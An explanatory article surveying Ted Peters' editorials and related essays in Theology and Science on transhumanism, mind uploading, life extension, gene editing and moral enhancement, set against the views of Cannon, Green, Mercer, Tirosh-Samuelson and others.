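# Ted Peters' Editorials in Theology and Science on Transhumanism and Artificial Intelligence

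## Ted Peters, his journal and the terms of the debate

Ted Peters (born 1941) is an American Lutheran theologian. He edits *Theology and Science*, an academic journal from Berkeley, California, with the physicist and theologian Robert John Russell. Since 2015 he has used the journal to assess transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. The discussion includes genetic enhancement and artificial intelligence (AI) because transhumanists see both as means to that end. Peters welcomes much of the technology but disputes the hope that engineering can deliver what Christians expect from God.

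### Peters and the journal

Peters is a systematic theologian, meaning he works out how Christian doctrines fit together. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) records a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1973, with a thesis on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, and two years as pastor of a Chicago church. He came to Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary in Berkeley in 1978. He took up the future as a subject early, publishing *Futures: Human and Divine* that same year. His one-volume account of Christian doctrine, now in its third edition, is titled *God: The World's Future*.

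Peters next turned to genetics. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health gave the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley a grant for a three-year study of the ethical and theological questions raised by the Human Genome Initiative, with Peters as principal investigator. According to CTNS's *History*, no theological organisation had received such a grant before. Peters followed the study with *Playing God? Genetic Determinism and Human Freedom* (1997). "Playing God" is a common accusation against people who alter life at a fundamental level, and genetic determinism is the belief that genes fix what a person is and does. He also sat on the ethics board of the biotechnology company Geron from 1998 to 2002, advised California's state stem cell institute from 2005 to 2015, and co-wrote a book on why Christians should support stem cell research. This record is strong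 evidence against reading his later warnings as hostility to biotechnology.

Russell founded the Center in 1981, after teaching physics at Carleton College. Since 2016 it has been a program of the Graduate Theological Union, a Berkeley consortium of seminaries and study centres from several faiths. Its purpose is what Russell calls creative mutual interaction, the idea that theology and science should learn from each other. In *Robert John Russell* (2023), a tribute on the religion website Patheos, Peters recalls refusing Russell's first invitation to join the Center's board because he knew too little science to work with scientists. Russell asked whether the scientists knew any theology, and when Peters said probably not, Russell replied that this made Peters and the scientists even.

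Peters edited another journal, *Dialog*, from 1993 to 2007. In his CV he dates his start at *Theology and Science* to 2000, but the journal did not yet exist. He may be counting years of preparation, though he does not explain the date. The starting year on CTNS's *Theology and Science* page is 2003. The Center's cumulative contents list, headed *Volume 22, Issue 4, November 2024* (2024), goes back to a first issue of March 2003, which has a short piece by Peters, "Truth in Editing", near the front. For anything in print, 2003 is the year to use.

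Routledge, part of Taylor & Francis, publishes the journal for the Center. It came out twice a year at first and has been quarterly since 2008. Outside scholars review the articles before publication. In his tribute to Russell, Peters writes that the two editors decided early on to invite authors who were not Christians and ask each to write from his or her own tradition. They wanted to avoid a blurred common language that no actual believer speaks. This policy helps explain how Catholic, Mormon and Buddhist essays on transhumanism appeared in a single issue in 2015.

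Others helped bring these subjects to the journal. Noreen Herzfeld wrote there on AI and the image of God in 2007, and Ilia Delio on transhumanism in 2012. Peters' editorials also deal with extraterrestrial life, evolution, cloning and distrust of science. Russell retired as head of the Center in May 2022. Peters still described himself as co-editor in *Resources for Public Theology* (2026), an index of his writings that he updated that March.

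### What transhumanists hope for

In *H+ 2* (2022), another Patheos column, Peters briefly defines most of the terms. He wrote it after the main editorials, so it is a guide to his vocabulary and not a record of what he argued in 2015 or 2018.

Transhumanism is often abbreviated as H+, for Humanity Plus. A posthuman is a being so changed by technology that it no longer counts as human in the present sense. Peters describes transhumanism as the process and the posthuman as its result. To show how large a change transhumanists have in mind, he reproduces a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It includes a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. It also includes near-complete control over one's sensory input, and psychological suffering becoming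 rare. Bostrom's last entry is any change of comparable size, which implies that one of these would be enough.

Engineers could produce greater intelligence by building a machine that thinks, which is artificial intelligence (AI), or by raising the intelligence of human beings, which is intelligence amplification (IA). A chess program is AI, while a brain implant that improved its owner's memory would be IA. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means an intelligence far beyond the human, whether in a machine or an enhanced person. A theologian has to ask what sort of thing an AI is, and what becomes of a person whose intelligence is amplified.

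Proposals for longer life also come in two versions. Radical life extension would use medicine and engineering to keep the body alive much longer or indefinitely. Its supporters treat ageing as a disease that doctors may one day cure. Cybernetic immortality would abandon the body and preserve the mind as information in a computer. Unlike radical life extension, it assumes that a mind is a pattern that can leave the brain and remain the same person.

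"Immortality" is an imprecise word for either. The philosopher Benedikt Göcke, whom Peters quotes at length in the column, notes that a body safe from natural death could still burn or be crushed. The universe will also eventually reach a state in which life is impossible. Aisha Musa, a scholar of Islam, argues that because death remains inevitable, a Muslim need not reject life extension on that ground. The Qur'an teaches that every soul will taste death, and this would still be true of a person who lived for thousands of years.

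### The theological vocabulary

Religious transhumanism combines transhumanism with a religious faith. Peters questions it mainly on the basis of the Christian doctrines of sin and grace. Sin here includes a lasting human tendency to do harm as well as particular bad acts. Grace is God's unearned gift, by which God does for people what they cannot do for themselves. If the fault lies in the people who make and use technology, better technology does not remove it and may extend its effects. Peters cites the Christian writer Carmen Fowler LaBerge for the point that a longer life may be good, but sin continues throughout it. A transhumanist could reply that some harmful traits have biological causes that medicine might also treat. The journal discussed this proposal, called moral enhancement, in 2018.

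The *imago Dei* is the teaching that human beings are made in the image of God. Theologians disagree over what the image consists in, and five models of it come up in the 2018 debate on enhancement. In the 2022 column, Peters places true humanity in the future rather than the past. He follows Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where Adam is the man of dust and the risen Christ is the last Adam, whose image believers will one day bear. On this reading, nobody is fully human yet. Peters can therefore agree with transhumanists that present human nature is unfinished, but he expects God to finish it.

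That expectation rests on prolepsis, the presence of a promised future ahead of time. Peters' main example is the resurrection of Jesus, which anticipates God's new creation. The resurrection looks like a breach of natural law, since dead people stayed dead at the time of the first Easter and still do. Peters explains it through Russell, who regards it as the first instance of a new law, under which everyone will rise when God renews the creation. This reasoning starts from trust in God's promise, so it guides believers on where to look for the human future but gives a sceptic no independent evidence.

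Peters bases most of what he says about technology on a distinction between two Latin terms for the future. *Futurum* is a future that grows out of present causes, commonly called progress. *Adventus* is a future that comes to the world from God as something new.

If medicine let a woman live for 500 years, the figure on Bostrom's list, her longer life would be an example of futurum, because it would grow out of things that already exist: cell biology, surgery, money and the work of earlier researchers. Her resurrection would be adventus. In Christian teaching it comes from God after death, and the rest of creation is renewed with her. The Catholic theologian Terence Nichols, whom Peters also cites, writes that eternal life "can only be attained through and after death". On this view, adding years does not bring it any closer. Göcke goes further and calls the length of a life irrelevant to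 the matter, since a short life can be morally exemplary and an endless one horrendous.

The contrast is less sharp than the example suggests. Peters adds that God's coming future loosens the hold of past causes at every moment, and that this makes human creativity possible. He borrows the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's description of human beings as "created co-creators", creatures who share in God's creating. But if adventus already works through human invention, a Christian transhumanist can ask why it would not also work through medicine or computing. The Christian Transhumanist Association, which began in 2014, holds a similar view. Its members believe that God's mission includes the renewal of creation, and that technology, joined with following Christ, can make people "more human". Peters thanks them for any real gain in human flourishing and insists only that such gains are penultimate.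 This answers the charge that he is against technology, but it leaves open how to tell, in a given case, where human work ends and God's begins.

Peters also uses the term *agape*, or self-giving love, which he ranks above intelligence. In the column he credits the scientist and theologian Arvin Gouw with the worry that AI and transhumanism both overvalue intelligence, and he asks whether intelligence or agape is the highest good. In 2019 he had already written an editorial on what intelligence is.

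### What a theologian can offer

Most people who work on AI or ageing do not believe that Jesus rose from the dead. To explain why they should listen to a theologian, Peters appeals to public theology, which is theology addressed to the wider society for the common good. He outlined it in *Public Theology* (2018), an article in the *International Journal of Public Theology*. There he adopts a scheme from David Tracy, who had sat on his doctoral committee, in which theology has three publics: the church, the academy and the culture at large. Theology starts in the church, undergoes criticism in the academy and then goes out to the wider culture. Peters gives public theology five tasks: pastoral care, reasoned defence of belief, a theology of nature, political thought and prophetic criticism.

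Peters' four-page editorial of February 2021, *Public Theology, Discourse Clarification, and Worldview Construction*, names in its title the two services he thinks a theologian can perform. He later placed it among his *manifesto articles on public theology*. He cites it for both services in *From Athens to Jerusalem*, a Patheos column from that September, which addresses the flood of distorted claims online. Clarifying discourse, he writes there, means helping people tell fact from fiction and science from pseudo-science, charitably and without denouncing or demonising anyone. A companion article, *Natural Science within Public Christian Philosophy and Public Systematic Theology* (2021), takes up the second service and urges Christian thinkers to offer a worldview that explains more of reality than its competitors do.

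Debates about transhumanism often need the first service, discourse clarification. In the 2022 column, Peters introduces futurum and adventus as an aid to it, and the argument about "immortality" shows how that can work. One person may use the word for a repaired body and another for a resurrected one, and both may suppose that they disagree about how to reach the same thing. An atheist can see this confusion as well as a Christian can, and can accept the correction without adopting Christian beliefs.

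Worldview construction requires more of the listener. In a paper for the Pacific Coast Theological Society, Peters (2026) names the gospel of Jesus Christ as the norm of theology, the standard for judging its own teaching. People who do not accept that standard can still compare worldviews by how much they explain, but they have no reason to treat the gospel as decisive. Peters recognizes that this may cause suspicion. In *Public Theology for the Common Good* (2023), he denies that public theology is evangelism in disguise and describes the theologian as one voice among many. That is a fair promise about conduct, but the grounds of the worldview remain Christian, and his case against transhumanism draws on both services.

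### The pieces in order of date

These pieces and the 2021 editorial are Peters' main contributions to the journal on transhumanism, enhancement and AI. The contents list does not sort pieces by type. Peters' CV lists the 2021 piece as an editorial, and the other labels are based on each piece's length and place in the issue. The May 2015 essay is harder to classify because it opens a themed section but runs to about twenty pages, while his editorials are usually four to six.

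- May 2015: "Theologians Testing Transhumanism" (introductory essay)
- August 2015: "CRISPR, the Precautionary Principle, and Bioethics", on a tool for editing genes (editorial)
- May 2018: "Playing God with Frankenstein" (editorial)
- August 2018: "Imago Dei, DNA, and the Transhuman Way" (research article)
- February 2019: "Intelligence? Not Artificial, but the Real Thing!" (editorial)
- February 2019: "Flashing the Yellow Traffic Light", on gene editing (research article)
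- May 2019: "Longevity Research: Theological Implications" (editorial)
- February 2021: "Public Theology, Discourse Clarification, and Worldview Construction" (editorial)

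## The 2015 editorial on transhumanism and the issue it introduced

The May 2015 issue of *Theology and Science* has seven pieces on transhumanism. Peters wrote the first, *Theologians Testing Transhumanism* (2015, pp. 130–149), and other authors wrote the remaining six. He offers the essay as a PDF on his website, Ted's Timely Take. His reasoning in this period is easiest to follow in a 2014 talk and a 2019 article, but since one came before the essay and the other came years after, neither is conclusive evidence of what the essay says.

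### How the issue came together

The essay shares its title with a project that Peters began with Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University. Peters writes in *Religious Transhumanism Resources* (2022), another of his Patheos columns, that the three had begun asking critical questions about ten years earlier, including whether transhumanism is idolatrous.

In 2014 Peters gave a talk, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, at the Religion and Transhumanism Conference in Piedmont, California. Lincoln Cannon of the Mormon Transhumanist Association asked the first question, which was whether Peters had compared transhumanism only with monotheism or with a wider range of religions, including ancient polytheism. Peters said the wider range, because he took his criteria from the history of religions. Cannon recalls in a blog post that Peters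 then invited him to submit a paper. The journal published it as *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015), also the title of the blog post, after a reviewer asked for changes of wording and fuller footnotes.

Other contributors belonged to the same circle. Green spoke at Piedmont on myths about Catholic teaching, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brian Green*, and his article has the same subject. Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest who wrote on Buddhist transhumanism, was probably in the audience, since Peters spoke of a Stanford conference they had both attended. *Transhumanism and Theology* (Cole-Turner, 2015) lists the remaining authors as Calvin Mercer, Nelson Kellogg and Ronald Cole-Turner himself. Two of the six, Cannon and LaTorra, advocated a religious transhumanism, so Peters did not limit the issue to theologians judging the movement from outside.

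### What Peters welcomed and what he rejected

In the 2014 talk, Peters took his account of transhumanism from a statement by the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+. The association expected technology to redesign the human condition, including ageing, suffering, the limits of human and artificial intellects, and confinement to Earth. Peters found the beliefs behind this programme in the transhumanist writer Simon Young, who held that reality is a process of growing complexity, that human beings have an innate will to evolve, and that they therefore ought to keep expanding their abilities. Peters pointed out that Young derives a moral duty from a description of nature.

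Peters liked much of this. He was the son of an automotive engineer and enjoyed people with big ideas, and he told his audience he hoped transhumanists would "give it their best shot". Even if they failed to reach utopia, they might produce better medical treatments. He also did not share many religious colleagues' fear of Prometheus, the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods and suffered for it.

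Peters' view of life extension became more favourable over time. In 2014 he reported that most scientists at Geron, the company he had advised, expected nobody to live past 120. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (*Scientia et Fides*, 2019), he was struck that life expectancy in much of the developed world had kept rising although demographers had expected it to level off. He asked whether the transhumanists might be the realistic ones.

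He rejected the belief that evolution aims at intelligence. In the talk he cited the biologist Francisco Ayala, who holds that reproductive fitness is the only measure of evolutionary success. By that measure beetles and ants do better than human beings. Peters concluded that transhumanists had projected two or three centuries of technological progress onto nature. This is a good argument against Young and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both call the coming transformation inevitable. It is much weaker against a transhumanist who thinks the transformation is merely possible and desirable. In a passage that Peters quotes in 2019, the philosopher Max More calls human nature one point on an evolutionary pathway, which people can learn to reshape, and this proposal does not depend on evolution having a direction.

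Peters also changed his answer on whether transhumanism is a religion. In 2014 he said yes and no, because it had a hope of transcendence, a call to sacrifice present humanity for its successors, and a utopia, but lacked the central leader and the worship that he associated with new religious movements. In 2019 he called it "already religious", with a dogma about evolution and a trust in intelligence to bring salvation. The later description relies on a broad definition of religion that includes any movement making ultimate claims. Cannon (2015) takes a middle position in *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, writing that transhumanism functions as a religion for some of its followers, but that using technology ethically to extend human abilities need not be religious.

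### Technology, intelligence and sin

In 2014 Peters backed his central objection, that better technology does not remove sin, with an argument from Langdon Gilkey, one of his teachers at Chicago, who had studied under the theologians Reinhold Niebuhr and Paul Tillich. These men had lived through two world wars, and they argued that every technical advance allows an equal increase in the power to destroy. Peters added graffiti and computer viruses as examples of damage people do for no good reason. An audience member replied that many people value graffiti as art and that virus writers often profit by stealing personal details. This reply undermines Peters' examples, though stealing personal details is still a misuse of computers.

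The word "equal" is harder to defend. Nuclear weapons have added far more to people's power to kill than eyeglasses have. Cannon cites the psychologist Steven Pinker for evidence that violence has declined as governments have grown more powerful. Peters can drop "equal" and keep the weaker claim that no technology is guaranteed to be used well. That claim is enough to refute a promise of utopia, but not to determine whether a particular invention is worth having.

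He next argues that greater intelligence would not make people good. In 2019 he compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, an ancient movement that taught salvation through knowledge. Gnostics blamed the human predicament on ignorance, whereas Christians blamed it on sin, which lies in the will. A person can know what is right and still do wrong, and greater intelligence would only make a fraudster more dangerous.

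One listener in Piedmont raised the possibility of moral enhancement. He suggested that, on Kurzweil's view, malice comes from desires, desires come from brain chemistry, and brain chemistry can be corrected. Peters replied with a story about Socrates, who expected his soul to be free of temptation once it left his body, and asked whether Kurzweil had something similar in mind. The listener himself was doubtful, since he could imagine uploaded minds being as nasty to each other as living people are. But Peters had not answered the point about chemistry. A drug that made people less cruel would change their desires without changing their intelligence, so an argument about the limits of intelligence does not address it. In 2019 he states that only divine grace can transform the will, but this is a Christian conviction and will not persuade someone who does not share it.

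Cannon accepts Peters' warning about power but finds in it a reason for hope. He assumes that humanity will survive long enough to become superintelligent, and that its descendants will have more destructive power than people have now. He reasons that beings with that much power would probably destroy themselves unless they were also more compassionate, so the survivors will probably be more compassionate. The argument's weak point is the assumption that only compassion could prevent destruction. A single ruler with complete control over everyone else might survive without compassion.

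Peters concludes that technical progress cannot deliver salvation, by which he means forgiveness, reconciliation with God and resurrection from the dead, all of which Christians receive as gifts. The conclusion follows from this definition, because nobody can manufacture a gift from God. It has force against transhumanists who say that science will supply what religion only promised, but not against those who only want longer and healthier lives.

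Russell Blackford, a philosopher sympathetic to transhumanism, had made a related objection in 2008. Replying to an earlier piece by Peters on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he wrote that a transhumanist could hold Peters' general position, so it could not be a critique of transhumanism. Peters' 2019 article gives this objection some support, because it quotes a definition by Nick Bostrom that includes technologies threatening human civilisation in the movement's subject. Sober transhumanists therefore already share much of Peters' caution, and his criticism applies mainly to the ebullient ones.

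### Uploading a mind

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is the hardest case for both sides. Peters quotes Kurzweil's description of it in the talk and again in 2019. Engineers would scan the important details of a brain and rebuild them in a sufficiently powerful computer. The result would have the person's entire personality, memory, skills and history, and with enough backups it could last indefinitely.

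The plan assumes that a person is a pattern of information. In the journal *Zygon*, Victoria Lorrimar quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that a human being is the process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". In 2014 Peters compared this view with two others. Materialists identify the mind with brain activity, while many theologians he knew preferred a relational account, in which intelligence depends on a body and a community. He had some sympathy for the view of a friend in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who believed that intelligence is spread throughout the body. Her example was a nightclub pianist who chats with a customer while his fingers keep playing.

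Peters called uploading a digital version of the dualism of body and soul, with all the difficulties that Plato and Descartes had. The comparison is only partly right. Descartes thought the soul was a separate, immaterial substance, but an uploaded mind would always need hardware, and Lorrimar describes the vision of uploading as resting on a material understanding of the self. Uploading therefore avoids Descartes' problem of how an immaterial thing moves a material one.

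Kurzweil's backups illustrate a different problem. If engineers started a copy while the original person was still alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still die. Someone who wants to survive needs a reason to think the copy is a continuation and not a replacement. Peters touched on this when he distinguished treating the mind as a calculator from preserving first-person experience.

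Even if the procedure works, a faithful copy of a jealous man would be jealous. If the engineers removed the jealousy, they would change his character and break the promise to preserve his entire personality. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), Peters calls the result an "unredeemed immortality", an endless extension of people's estrangement from God. This is his best argument about uploading because he grants that the engineers succeed completely.

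Mercer, a scholar of religion at East Carolina University, thinks theology should change in response to such possibilities, and says so in the title of his article in the 2015 issue, "Whole Brain Emulation Requires Enhanced Theology, and a 'Handmaiden'". In *Bodies and Persons* (2015), published two months earlier in *Dialog*, he contrasts the resurrection of the body with the disembodied intelligence that radical transhumanists seek. He takes Peters' criticism as a caution but asks Christians to be more open. Mercer later addressed the wider question in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, which treats uploaded minds, cyborgs and artificial superintelligence as beings whose status theologians will have to assess.

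Mercer gave his reasons more fully in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026), an exchange on Peters' Substack. Paul wrote that the dead will rise with an imperishable "spiritual body". Mercer argues that if a person can change that much and remain the same person, Christians have room to think about radical enhancement too. He adds that theologians already discuss intelligent life on other planets without supposing that it would lower human worth, and he asks for the same generosity towards posthumans. The first argument does not fully support his conclusion, because in the resurrection God guarantees that the person who rises is the person who died, and a scanner provides no such guarantee. The second is stronger because it concerns how to treat a new being, whether or not it was once human.

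In reply, Peters agreed with Mercer that technology cannot save anyone from sin, and added that there was little more to say. He did not answer the argument about the standing of posthumans.

### Whether God works through technology

Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian, asks whether God works through technology, a question that Peters' distinction between progress and God's coming future makes difficult. In the abstract of *Going beyond the human* (2015), which follows Peters' essay in the issue, he says that transhumanists and Christians both expect human beings to change, but transhumanists attribute the change to technology and Christians to grace. He answers that God does work through technology, provided that Christians regard the result as God's doing. Peters had said something similar in Piedmont. When a listener told him that engineers have to build heaven for themselves, he answered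 that God prompts visions of a better world and engineers help to close the gap.

Cannon goes much further. Latter-day Saint scripture, as he reads it, teaches that God has a body and that minds are material. He adds the teaching of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, that God was once as human beings are now. Becoming like God is therefore the proper end of human life, and the charge of pride loses much of its force. He reports the view of some Mormon transhumanists that their faith actually requires transhumanism, and builds an argument for it on four premises:

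- God commands people to take part in his work, using the means he has ordained.
- Science and technology are among those means.
- God's work is to help people attain Godhood.
- A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of Godhood.

Cannon concludes that God commands people to use science and technology to help each other attain such a body. He supports the second premise with passages in which God has the prophet Nephi build a ship and gives him a compass. Those passages show that God ordains tools for particular tasks, but not that tools are a means to every part of God's work, which the conclusion requires. *What is Mormon Transhumanism? And is it Mormon?*, a longer critique published by the Interpreter Foundation, a Latter-day Saint organisation, argues that the premises misread scripture and doctrine. Peters' disagreement with Cannon is partly about Mormonism itself, since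 Lutherans such as Peters do not believe that God was once a human being who became God.

LaTorra's Buddhist transhumanism does not have to account for a creator. His article, which Giulio Prisco (2015) summarises in *Michael LaTorra explains Buddhist Transhumanism in a nutshell*, describes a movement that keeps the Buddhist aims of reducing suffering and reaching awakening but adds scientific knowledge and technology as aids. He cites a saying that it is better to cover one's feet than to cover the whole earth. Many transhumanists would rather cover the earth, he says, while a Buddhist transhumanist would give everyone shoes and also make large regions safe for bare feet. LaTorra finds nothing in the Buddha's teaching that forbids this. Prisco, also a transhumanist, wants to keep his individual awareness and worries about the goal of nirvana, which to many Westerners sounds like losing it.

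Green, by contrast, wanted to clear away false conflicts so that the real ones would stand out. In *Transhumanism and Roman Catholicism* (2015), he denies that the Church opposes life extension in practice or in principle, that it opposes human genetic manipulation, and that it refuses to let patients die in hospital. The real tensions he identifies are that physical immortality is very improbable, that enhancement raises serious concerns about injustice and inequality, that transhuman omnipotence is impossible, and that utopianism is extremely dangerous. A Catholic can accept all of these points and still support medical research on ageing. In a reply to Sandra Ham, Green (2022) said that she had misunderstood him in her 2016 commentary on his article, as had Cole-Turner and Cannon in theirs.

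Peters' 2019 article appears to conflict with Green's point about genetics. Peters quotes the Vatican document *Communion and Stewardship* and reports that it condemns changing inherited genetic identity as "radically immoral", but in the quoted passage those words apply to producing a subhuman being. The passage also rejects genetic modification aimed at producing a superhuman, so Green cannot mean that the Church accepts every kind of manipulation.

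Kellogg's published position is clearest in "In Praise of Boundaries: Understanding Mortality as an Ally", a later chapter in *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022), which Peters edited with Gouw and Green. As the chapter's title indicates, Kellogg opposes treating death as a disease, but his 2015 article may not make the same argument.

### How far a Christian can go

Mercer thinks Peters is too guarded, but Peters' talk in Piedmont could be criticized for not being guarded enough, because he encouraged transhumanists and offered no rule for deciding what they should leave alone. In 2024 he quotes with approval a sentence from *Christ and Evolution* (2009) by Celia Deane-Drummond, a theologian at Oxford. She writes that we need not reject such technology totally, but that it has proper limits, which depend on goals that express the common good.

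Since 2019, when he published a chapter called "Boarding the Transhumanist Train: How Far Should the Christian Ride?", Peters has used a train ride as an image for how far a Christian may go with transhumanism. In a short statement for a transhumanist website, Peters (2020) said that a realistic transhumanist zeal would be great. In his 2022 Patheos column on the posthuman, the theologian boards the train tentatively and asks whether to ride all the way to the posthuman or get off early. The image is useful only if Christians can tell where to get off, and in 2024 Peters came closer to saying where. He largely endorses Benedikt Göcke's "moderate" transhumanism, which accepts enhancements that widen human abilities but stops before replacing human beings with posthumans. It also rules out any enhancement that would damage a person's moral freedom.

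In the same article, Peters proposes a "Transhumanist Christianity". He prefers this to "Christian transhumanism" because the noun names the main commitment. He fears that a Christian transhumanist is a transhumanist first and may end up with beliefs about human nature that Christianity cannot accept. In a transhumanist Christianity, the Christian mission would determine which technologies to adopt, and he suggests that it might even become something like a denomination. He sets three conditions: Christians must thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means to religious ends, and rely on grace for salvation because sin persists.

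These conditions exclude fewer people than one might expect. Cole-Turner could accept all of them, since he already attributes whatever technology achieves to God. Cannon also treats technology as a means to a religious end, though he and Peters would disagree about what that end is and how much of it people must achieve themselves. The conservative writer Wesley J. Smith would reject Christian transhumanism altogether. In a 2022 article that Peters discusses, Smith argues that transhumanism is materialist and utopian, and that nobody can be a Christian transhumanist any more than a Christian Muslim. Peters can reply that his version has dropped the materialism and the utopianism. But a secular transhumanist could then raise a new form of Blackford's objection and ask what makes that version transhumanist, beyond a Christian's ordinary approval of useful technology.

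## The 2018 editorial on Frankenstein and the issues on enhancement

In 2018, *Theology and Science* published two debates on human enhancement. In the May issue, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism at Arizona State University, attacked the transhumanist pursuit of perfection, and Green and Gouw replied. In the August issue, contributors argued over whether genetic engineers could make people more virtuous. Peters wrote the May editorial and a research article for the August issue.

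### Frankenstein and "playing God"

*Playing God with Frankenstein* (2018) is a six-page editorial published two hundred years after Mary Shelley's novel. Shelley's Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, recoils from it and abandons it, and the creature takes revenge by killing people he loves. Her subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, refers to him. Peters lists the piece among his blogs and editorials on Ted's Timely Take. He wrote about Frankenstein and "playing God" both before and after the editorial. Those works show how he understands the two ideas, but not how he argued in the editorial.

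Peters opened *Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?* (2017) with Liam Scarlett's ballet of *Frankenstein*. He quotes the San Francisco Ballet's programme on the story's three themes: the consequences of abandonment, the risks of tampering with the creation of human life, and the power of love given or withheld. Only the second is an objection to making new forms of life. If Victor's worst fault was to abandon his creature, the lesson is that makers must care for what they make, which a scientist could do without stopping work. In his 2022 Patheos column, Peters attributes hubris to Prometheus and recklessness to Frankenstein. More caution in the laboratory would correct the recklessness but not the hubris.

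Peters analysed the phrase "playing God" in a 1999 essay, *Playing God with Our Evolutionary Future*. According to Counterbalance's summary, he distinguishes three meanings: learning God's secrets through science, making decisions about life and death, and altering life and steering evolution. Critics of genetic engineering usually mean the steering of evolution. Peters replies that God's creation is still changing and that human beings, as created co-creators, may help to shape it. He concludes that people should be open to improving their genetic inheritance.

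Peters still finds a serious warning in the phrase "playing God." In *Are We Asking Our Scientists to Play God?*, also on Counterbalance, he cites a Time/CNN poll in which 58 percent of people thought that altering human genes was against God's will. He traces the objection to a fear of pride. In this sense, scientists play God when they confuse their knowledge with the wisdom to decide how to use it. An atheist can share that concern, so the definition is useful in public debate. However, bankers and generals also overrate their own wisdom, so the definition no longer identifies anything special about genes.

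Some transhumanists welcome the accusation. In the Patheos column, Peters quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who coined the word "theomimesis" for attempts to acquire God's point of view and suggested that transhumanism has this aim. Peters also quotes Simon Young, who blames the Frankenstein myth on a cowardly fear of the unknown. Peters suggests that the myth fills a gap left where traditional religion has withdrawn. If he is right, the fear of Frankenstein is largely secular, and Christians have no special duty to defend it.

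Peters calls this fear "Frankenfear", a word he put in the title of a 2018 book chapter. He links it to specific risks in *Are We Closer to Free Market Eugenics?* (2019), an article in *Zygon*. The gene-editing tool CRISPR may cut DNA in the wrong place, leave a person with a mixture of genetically different cells, or have unexpected effects on how genes work. Even a correct edit may do harm much later. These risks are reasons to wait for better techniques, but not to stop research. Peters reports seven ethical principles that the US National Academies set out in 2017, and remarks that they lacked the enforcement power to restrain He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. In the February 2019 issue of *Theology and Science*, Peters used a flashing yellow traffic light, which tells drivers to take care, as his image for gene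 editing.

### Perfection and human limits

Tirosh-Samuelson's objection would stand even if every technique were safe. *In Pursuit of Perfection* (2018), her paper from the 2017 Russell Research Conference, rejects transhumanism as a plan to make the human species obsolete. Peters quotes her claim that it rests on the belief that biological humanity is inherently flawed and "has no right to exist". He explains that Jewish thinkers tend to accept suffering and death as part of human life, so the movement's messianic tone unnerves them.

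Her phrase overstates what many transhumanists believe. In the definition Peters quoted in 2019, Max More says that human nature has no claim on our allegiance. That view allows people to change themselves but does not deny anyone the right to stay as they are. Her charge applies better to those who look forward to posthumans replacing human beings.

A year before his reply, *The Technology of Holiness* (2018), Green argued in an article on Catholicism and technological progress that Christians should be "techno-progressive" by using technology for human development and directing it away from evil. He shares Tirosh-Samuelson's distrust of perfection. In a later interview, which the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics reproduces as *Religious Transhumanism 12*, he says that people can and should become morally better. But he rejects using technology to manipulate them into an impossible ideal,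 such as the unselfish "communist man" of the last century. Green therefore objects to utopian goals and coercion, while Tirosh-Samuelson objects to treating human limits as defects.

Gouw's reply, *Optimistic Yet Disembodied* (2018), has the same subtitle as her article, "The Misguided Transhumanist Vision". The disembodiment he criticizes in the main title applies to mind uploading but hardly at all to gene therapy or extending the body's lifespan.

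He explained his differences with her more fully in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), an exchange on Peters' Substack. He thinks she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism, and so makes the end of humanity seem inevitable, just as transhumanists do with progress. A medical researcher, he points out that gene therapy does not replace humanity and that an implant that restores a paralysed person's movement is a treatment. He also finds her idea of human nature static. He expects God's grace to transform human beings, perhaps partly through technology. But he agrees that enhancement can become an attempt at self-salvation and that technical progress is not moral progress.

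The complaint about a static human nature is only partly fair, because someone can believe that human nature changes and still object to a plan to replace human beings. But it does point to the main disagreement. Gouw takes the risen Christ as the model of true humanity, so he can regard the present human form as temporary. Tirosh-Samuelson argues as a Jewish humanist and does not start from that belief.

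### Mark Walker's proposal to engineer virtue

The August issue covered moral enhancement, which a listener had raised with Peters in Piedmont. Michael Burdett and Victoria Lorrimar, not Peters, wrote its editorial, *Deification and Creaturehood in an Age of Enhancement* (2018). Deification is the Christian teaching that God brings human beings to share in the divine life.

The others discussed a proposal by the philosopher Mark Walker, who posted an early version online as *Genetic Virtue* (2003) and later published *Enhancing genetic virtue* (2009) in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. The 2003 essay begins with a fight among about 90 teenagers in an affluent part of Canada, which left one dead and three in critical condition. Walker argues that poverty cannot explain such an event. Since evil occurs in every known society, he infers that some of it comes from human nature, and that better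 upbringing can reduce it but may never remove it. The inference is not secure, because every known society has also brought up its children imperfectly. Walker treats this as an empirical question that his programme might help to answer.

His Genetic Virtue Program would proceed in four steps:

1. Ethicists describe the virtues and the behaviour to expect from people who have them. Walker starts with truthfulness, justice and caring for others.
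2. Psychologists measure how far people behave in these ways and break each virtue into simpler traits. Caring, for example, might include empathy, protectiveness and a readiness to comfort others.
3. Psychologists study twins, families and adopted children to estimate how much of each trait people inherit.
4. Geneticists look for the genes involved. Doctors could then choose the most promising embryos for implantation, or engineers could alter an embryo's genes.

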